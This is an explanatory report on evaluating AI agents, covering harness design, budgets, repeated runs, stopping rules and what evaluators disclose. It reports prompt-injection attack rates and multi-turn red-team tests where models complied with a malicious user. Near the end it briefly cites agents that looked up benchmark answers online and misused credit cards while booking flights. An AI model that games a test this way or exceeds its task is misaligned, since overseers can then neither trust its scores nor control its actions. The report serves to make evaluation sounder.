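| Model | First benchmark, no policy | First benchmark, with policy | Second benchmark, no policy | Second benchmark, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
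| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Inkling was easier to attack than GPT-OSS on both benchmarks without the policy, but harder to attack on both with it. A few sentences in the harness's prompt thus reversed a safety ranking. Someone deciding whether to use Inkling would need to know which prompt the test used and whether their own harness contains anything similar.

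The card also warns that Nemotron 3 Ultra's low rates partly reflect how little it did. It completed only 22% of the second benchmark's tasks even without an attack, so it often did not get far enough to carry out an attacker's instructions. Kimi K2.5's low cheating rate presents the same difficulty.

The number of turns made a large difference in another pair of tests, run by Reflection AI. The first test gave 13 models a fixed record of an agent's work and checked whether their next message carried out a harmful action. Eight of the models, including Beam, never did. In the second test, an AI playing a malicious user pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as the model responded. The same eight models complied in 4.4% to 37.0% of runs (14.5% for Beam). The scenarios and grading also differed, so the extra turns may not account for the whole increase. But the zeros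 in the first test did not mean that these models would refuse a persistent user.

Companies often have good reasons not to publish full transcripts, especially of dangerous requests. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that evaluators who withhold transcripts can still share how they configured their runs and how they checked the transcripts for cheating. Reflection's description of Mirror is a good example of sharing the configuration.

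### When to stop

After a model fails a test, someone can always propose trying to elicit the capability with a better prompt, another tool, further training or ten times the budget. If failures never counted as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, no test could clear the model, and its developer would have little reason to run one.

One reply is that failures are evidence of safety, and that the evidence is stronger when evaluators have tried harder to get the model to succeed. A model that fails 50 long attempts in several good harnesses is less likely to be dangerous than one that fails a single short attempt. Evaluators can also check whether more effort still improves performance. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which gave METR some reason to stop. AISI had much less reason to stop on its cyber ranges, because performance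 was still rising at 100 million tokens.

Another reply is to match the test to a plausible attacker's resources. AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford. If model A's curve continued at the same slope and costs rose in proportion to tokens, it would reach 60% at about 2.4 billion tokens, or roughly $480 per attempt. That is still cheap for a criminal with one valuable target, but an evaluator making ten attempts on each of 100 tasks would pay about $480,000.

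Irregular proposes a stopping rule based on cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is tiny, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point.

This rule can stop a test too early. If every attempt uses its full budget, model A needs the fewest tokens per success with a budget of about 3 million, but it succeeds only 8% of the time at that budget and can reach 30% with 50 million. The smaller budget is relevant to an attacker who can try many times, since 16 independent attempts with 3 million tokens each would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. But all 16 would probably fail on the tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million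 tokens.

More elicitation is not always better. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a harness to the test tasks may be measuring their own knowledge of the answers, which was ARC Prize's objection to custom harnesses. In a safety test, this is a problem only if a real attacker would lack the same knowledge. For example, a prompt can fairly explain a common hacking tool but not reveal the test network's passwords.

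Results can quickly become outdated, whatever limit evaluators choose. The Mythos Preview version that completed both cyber ranges was newer than the one in AISI's previous report, and AISI noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

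## Standards for a comparison an evaluator can defend

Evaluators can't run every model in every harness with an unlimited budget, so they must choose which conditions to keep equal and which claims to give up. Two groups of researchers proposed standards for these choices in 2026. One wanted every model to run in the same harness, while the other would let evaluators choose the harness as long as they disclose it and either keep it fixed or vary it systematically.

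### One harness for every model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that researchers can credit a difference in scores to the models only if everything around the models stays the same. They give examples of easily overlooked differences. If a model's tool call contains a stray comma, a strict harness counts it as a failure, while a lenient one repairs it. One benchmark's prompt has about 200 words, while the prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose harness, has about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure.

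Their framework fixes how a benchmark runs but not what it tests.

| Fixed for every model | Left to each benchmark |
|---|---|
| How the harness calls the model | The tasks |
| How it stores and shortens the history | The tools on offer |
| How it reads tool requests and reports errors | The setting, such as a shop or a code project |
| How the environment resets, and which version runs | What counts as success |

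The environment is on the list because it can change even when the harness stays the same. BrowseComp, a test of web research, uses the live web. Other researchers who saved copies of the pages found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

Any such standard will become outdated, so Zhu and colleagues propose numbered versions. Evaluators would report each score with the version used and compare scores only within the same version. MLPerf, a standard test of AI hardware, already works this way. The standard would not cover products such as Claude Code and Codex, because their customers want the best package rather than a controlled comparison.

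Zhu and colleagues compare the framework to a wind tunnel, which keeps air speed and density constant so that engineers can compare wings. But one wing may give more lift at low speed and another at high speed, so a test at one speed can't show which is better in general. A test with a single harness has the same limitation when the difference in scores between models depends heavily on the harness, as it did for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.

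The choice of standard harness also matters. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, and cite HAL's general harness, which uses it, as evidence that the approach is practical. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored half as much in that harness as in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and the harness often ended customer-service conversations before HAL could grade them. Zhu and colleagues would also treat scores from custom harnesses as directly comparable if the harnesses handle model calls, tools and memory in the same way. That standard seems too loose, since Reflection AI reversed the order of two models in a safety test by adding a few sentences to its harness's prompt.

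### Disclosure with a fixed harness or a grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs as valid, a fixed harness and a grid in which every model runs in every harness. Under their proposal, evaluators using either design would publish a Harness Card that covers seven areas: where the agent runs and within what limits, its tools, its context and memory, its loop and retries, its logs, the checks on its output, and its permissions.

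Disclosure doesn't stop someone from trying ten harnesses and publishing an accurate card for the one that most favours their model. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing the harnesses before seeing any scores, or by having someone with no stake in the result choose them.

For grids, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the variance across models and across harnesses, the number of ranking reversals, and a measure called partial eta squared:

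η² = SS(interaction) / (SS(interaction) + SS(error))

SS stands for sum of squares, and the error is the variation between repeated runs. In the paper's own grid of three models and three harnesses, the published runs give an SS of 32.6 for the interaction and 3.0 for the error, so η² is 0.92. The interaction accounts for only about 9% of the variance in the average scores, but a reader could easily take an η² of 0.92 to mean that it mattered most. The measure leaves out the main effect of the harness and compares the interaction only with the variation between runs. A plain table of all nine scores is easier to interpret.

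The small error term is also a little surprising. In each of the nine cells, the two runs of 100 tasks differ by at most one success, although Liu and Han found that a rerun changed the result on 13% of hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues call these their "final" runs. Their Harness Card has no field for how many runs the evaluators did or how they chose which to report, so even a complete card wouldn't show whether there were other runs.

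### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the version label of one harness had since come to refer to different code.

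They then searched twelve well-known benchmark papers and their code repositories for five kinds of information:

- benchmark identity, meaning the version, the set of tasks and the grader
- the harness, including its prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment
- inference settings, such as the model, the date and the number of attempts
- cost in tokens, time or money
- failures, counted by type and linked to tasks.

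A paper scored 1 for full disclosure of a field, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. Four of the papers introduced static benchmarks, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program without acting in an environment.

| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
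| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or gave a digest of the software environment. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the software's contents, so it changes if the software does. Several papers gave a tag instead, which a developer can later attach to different software.

The gap between the agent papers and the other group comes mostly from cost and benchmark identity. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls down the agent papers' average, but this contradicts their own numbers, which give an average of 0.36 without that field.

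The audit is small, and a single auditor scored every paper in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor relied on the abstract and the repository's documentation because the papers failed to convert to HTML, and may have missed some details, including costs. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it can't show how well developers document their scores in 2026, although Marie complained of similar gaps in that September's launch tables.

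Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They therefore recommend that harnesses record the omitted information automatically after every run, and provide a template. Automatic recording seems more likely to work than asking reviewers to notice what a paper left out.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined a larger sample of 227 papers in which a language model judged competing systems. About 20% of papers reported replication and 46% reported any uncertainty, counting only papers where each was applicable. A language model extracted this information from the papers, and it agreed with human checks about 88% of the time.

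### Matching the design to the claim

No single design supports every claim, so evaluators should write down the sentence they hope to publish before they choose a harness.

| Claim | Design | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B under equal conditions | One fixed harness for both, then a check in a second harness | Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 points in PI |
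| Model A can do at least this much | The best harness found for each model, with equal effort and budgets | Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on an ARC-AGI-3 variant that it nearly perfected in Duke's harness |
| Product A is better than product B | Native harnesses with the settings customers get | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29% in HAL's general harness and 62% in Claude Code |
| Models have improved since last year | Old models rerun in the current harness | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from harnesses with different memory |

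The second harness used for a model ranking should differ from the first in a way that is likely to affect the results, such as its memory or tools. joelniklaus's *Harness Leaderboard*, a public page that ranks coding harnesses for a chosen model by accuracy, cost and reliability, may help evaluators choose one. If the models' order reverses between the two harnesses, evaluators should publish both results and not rank the models. If the order stays the same, that gives the ranking some support, but a third harness could still produce a different order.

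Comparing the best each model can do requires equal effort on each model's harness. The best of five harnesses tends to beat the best of two by luck alone. Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing each model's harness on practice tasks and then scoring it on new ones. A safety evaluator may have good reason to spend more effort on the model closest to a dangerous threshold, but shouldn't then use the results to rank the models.

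Product comparisons are already common. The chart for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 research tasks, lists a harness with every model. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% in Codex. These scores compare combinations of model and harness, although the page calls Claude Opus 5 the strongest model evaluated. Kimi K3 scored 7.1% in Claude Code, which its developer didn't build, so that score isn't a fair test of Kimi in its native harness. In Li and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen.

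A trend is harder to measure because an old model may be poorly suited to a newer harness. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* added tools, skills and helper agents in stages and found that leading models could start failing tasks they had previously solved. The largest loss, on its measure of retained performance, was 34.7%. Rerunning an old model only in the current harness could therefore exaggerate progress. It is safer to also run the new model in the old harness, which completes the two-by-two grid. If the old model is no longer available, a third model that ran in both harnesses can provide a rough correction, but it will be wrong if changing the harness helped the two models by different amounts.

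### Checking the test before the models

Many errors in earlier comparisons were unrelated to the models' ability. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists incomplete graders, exploitable harnesses and missing statistical tests among the common flaws of agent benchmarks.

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, recommends reusing existing tasks and tools so that evaluators can focus on expertise and checking. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the guide's worked example, in which a laboratory wants an agent to analyse light scattered by graphene samples by fitting curves to the peaks in each spectrum. Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman wrote a script that skipped the fitting and only read off the peak heights. It got the expected ratio in all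 eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so they added a check on the fitted values.

Six models each attempted every task three times. The open model gpt-oss-120b failed in 13 of its 24 runs. In 11 of those it produced no results file, and in the other two its fit was wrong. This difference is visible in the logs but not in the score of 11 out of 24. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can analyse spectra should find out why the files were missing before concluding anything from the score.

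These lessons, and the failures in earlier tests, suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the claim, the harnesses, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for repeating an attempt. This prevents evaluators from choosing the conditions after seeing who wins.
2. Give the grader a known correct solution, a shortcut and an agent that does nothing. TAU-bench passed agents that did nothing on some tasks, and CORE-Bench rejected correct answers over rounding.
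3. Run every model on practice tasks and read the logs. Look for blocked requests, missing files and tool calls that the harness couldn't read, since some models in Epoch AI's tests often failed to call their tools.
4. Freeze the harness and the grader. Joel Zhang improved Gemini's harness while its first game of Pokémon was in progress, which made that run impossible to compare with Claude's.
5. Run the test, and confirm that the grader examined every attempt.

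### What to publish

Readers can rarely check a score against an independent one. According to a study that the Hugging Face guide cites, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. The evaluator's report therefore has to contain enough detail for someone else to find a mistake.

| Item | What to state | Failure that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Version number and digest | Epoch AI's scores changed significantly after its 2026 upgrade |
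| Observations | Everything the model sees, including the full prompt | Gemini had a text map in Pokémon and Claude did not |
| Tools | Each tool and how it reports errors | On GAIA, one harness had a browser and others a search tool |
| Memory rule | What the harness keeps, shortens and deletes | GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it kept its reasoning |
| Budgets | Limits on actions, tokens, time and money, and how often agents hit them | Models solved some hacking tasks only after 10 million tokens |
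| Number of runs | Attempts per task, and the spread | Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% in one harness |
| Selection rule | Whether the score is an average, a best result or a rerun | Schema's developers reran games with low scores and kept the better result |
| Human changes | Every edit or hint after the first scored attempt | Zhang told Gemini to talk to a character twice |
| Graded fraction | How many attempts the grader examined | HAL graded only 51% of one harness's conversations |
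| Cost | Tokens, prices and total | HAL doubled the cost of 70 runs |
| Logs | Full records, or a way for auditors to see them | Liu found HAL's errors in its records |

How often agents hit a limit deserves more attention than it usually gets. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Park also describes, found that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when agents had more time per task, so the audit attributed it more to the time limit than to ability. The two harnesses' scores alone would not have shown readers this.

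Repeated runs are equally important. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Akata (2026) reports more than 18,000 attempts at four scientific tasks in which agents had to find and operate a specialist model. About 54% of the variance in results was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The information given to the agent had a larger effect than the model's size or the time limit, which is a good reason to publish the exact prompt.

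Evaluators who read logs can find behaviour that no one thought to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that misused credit cards while booking flights.

### A completed report

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models on an unpublished puzzle game with 40 test levels. The game pauses while a model generates its response.

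| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned claim | Model A completes more levels than model B under equal conditions |
| Harness version | Harness 1, version 2.3, for the main test; harness 2, version 1.1, for the check; digests published |
| Observations | One screenshot after each action and the same published prompt; no data from the game's memory |
| Tools | Button presses and a notes file; harness 2 also runs Python |
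| Memory rule | Harness 1 keeps the last 50 screenshots and all notes; harness 2 compacts the history at 80% of the context window; both keep the model's reasoning |
| Budgets | 300 actions and 2 million tokens per attempt; no time limit |
| Number of runs | Three attempts per level for each model in each harness, 480 in total |
| Selection rule | Average of all attempts; attempts repeated only after a connection error |
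| Human changes | None after the first scored attempt |
| Graded fraction | 480 of 480, after three repeats for model B in harness 2 |
| Cost | $216 in harness 1 and $306 in harness 2 |
| Logs | Public for ten practice levels; open to auditors for the test levels |

The results are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 1 | 78 of 120 (65.0%) | 60 of 120 (50.0%) | +15.0 | +2 to +28 |
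| Harness 2 | 84 of 120 (70.0%) | 75 of 120 (62.5%) | +7.5 | −5 to +20 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole levels, because attempts at the same level tend to have similar results. The action limit ended 14 of model A's attempts and 31 of model B's in harness 1.

The evaluator can publish this sentence:

> In harness 1, with at most 300 actions per attempt, model A completed 65% of attempts on 40 unpublished levels and model B completed 50%, a lead of 15 points (95% interval 2 to 28). In harness 2, model A led by 7.5 points, which could be due to chance.

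It is long, but each part is necessary. About half of model B's failures in harness 1 came at the action limit, so model B might catch up with a larger budget. The check in harness 2 also favors model A but doesn't confirm the ranking. It also doesn't show that harness 2 narrows the gap, because the change of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 9. "Model A is better at games" would be far too broad, since the test covered one game.

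### Bias, cost, secrecy and tuning

A fixed harness will suit some models better than others, and it will eventually go out of date. Numbered versions deal with ageing but not with bias. A second harness can reveal some of the bias, as can labelled conditions like the two ARC Prize uses. Zhu and colleagues defend controlled tests by comparing them to a written exam, and say that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol's results give reason to doubt this. It did badly on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness and much better with memory settings that OpenAI also uses in its products. A poor result in a fixed harness is good evidence about ordinary use only if the harness resembles what people use.

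Cost is a weak reason to avoid a grid on coding tasks like those Zhang and colleagues used. Their grid of three models and three harnesses cost $215.79, and the runs in the most elaborate harness cost only 10% more than those in the simplest. The objection is stronger for long games, since a single ARC-AGI-3 run of GPT-6 Astra could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In that case, an evaluator can run the full test in the fixed harness and only a random sample of tasks in the second.

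Developers may keep a native harness's code secret or change it without notice. Evaluators can still compare products without the code, which many customers never see, but they need to record each product's version, the date, the settings and what the agent did. The date matters because a provider can also replace the model without changing its name. If the code is secret, evaluators can't explain the result, so they shouldn't credit a product's win to its model.

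Publishing a harness also lets developers train their models on its tools and prompts. The Hugging Face guide recommends keeping the test tasks private if necessary but publishing the harness, the grading method and the reasons behind the tasks. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. According to Park, Google DeepMind has piloted the use of secure hardware that hides the test prompts from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. A cheaper precaution is to keep the choice of second harness secret until the test. If a model's score drops much more than its rivals' scores on the second harness, its developer may have tuned it to the public one, though the second harness may also just suit it badly.

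### A version for a small budget

When money is short, new tasks usually add more precision than repeated attempts. If both models attempt each of n tasks r times, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

standard error = √((τ² + σ²/r) / n)

Here τ² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task, and σ² measures the luck in a single pair of attempts. Suppose τ² is 0.076 and σ² is 0.30 in the invented game.

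| Levels | Attempts per level | Attempts per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 9.7 points |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 6.6 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 5.6 points |

With 120 attempts per model, playing 120 levels once each is better than playing 40 levels three times each. Evaluators should still repeat a few tasks to see how much the results vary by chance.

For a small comparison, an evaluator could run both models once on 60 levels in an existing, fixed harness, then on 20 of those levels in a second harness. At the completed report's average cost per attempt, this would cost about $159 instead of $522. The main test would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the evaluator could distinguish only a lead of about 16 points or more from chance. The check on 20 levels could reveal a broken tool or a very large reversal, but not a modest one.

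Some safeguards need few or no model calls. Evaluators can test the grader with a known solution and a do-nothing agent, read the log of every failed attempt, and fill in all eleven items of the checklist. They don't need their own hardware either. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) tested six open models on a long engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's hosted services.

An evaluator who can test only one model in one harness shouldn't rank it against anyone else's published score. But "Model A in harness 1, version 2.3, completed 39 of 60 levels within 300 actions each" is still a useful result, and another evaluator can later run a second model under the same conditions.
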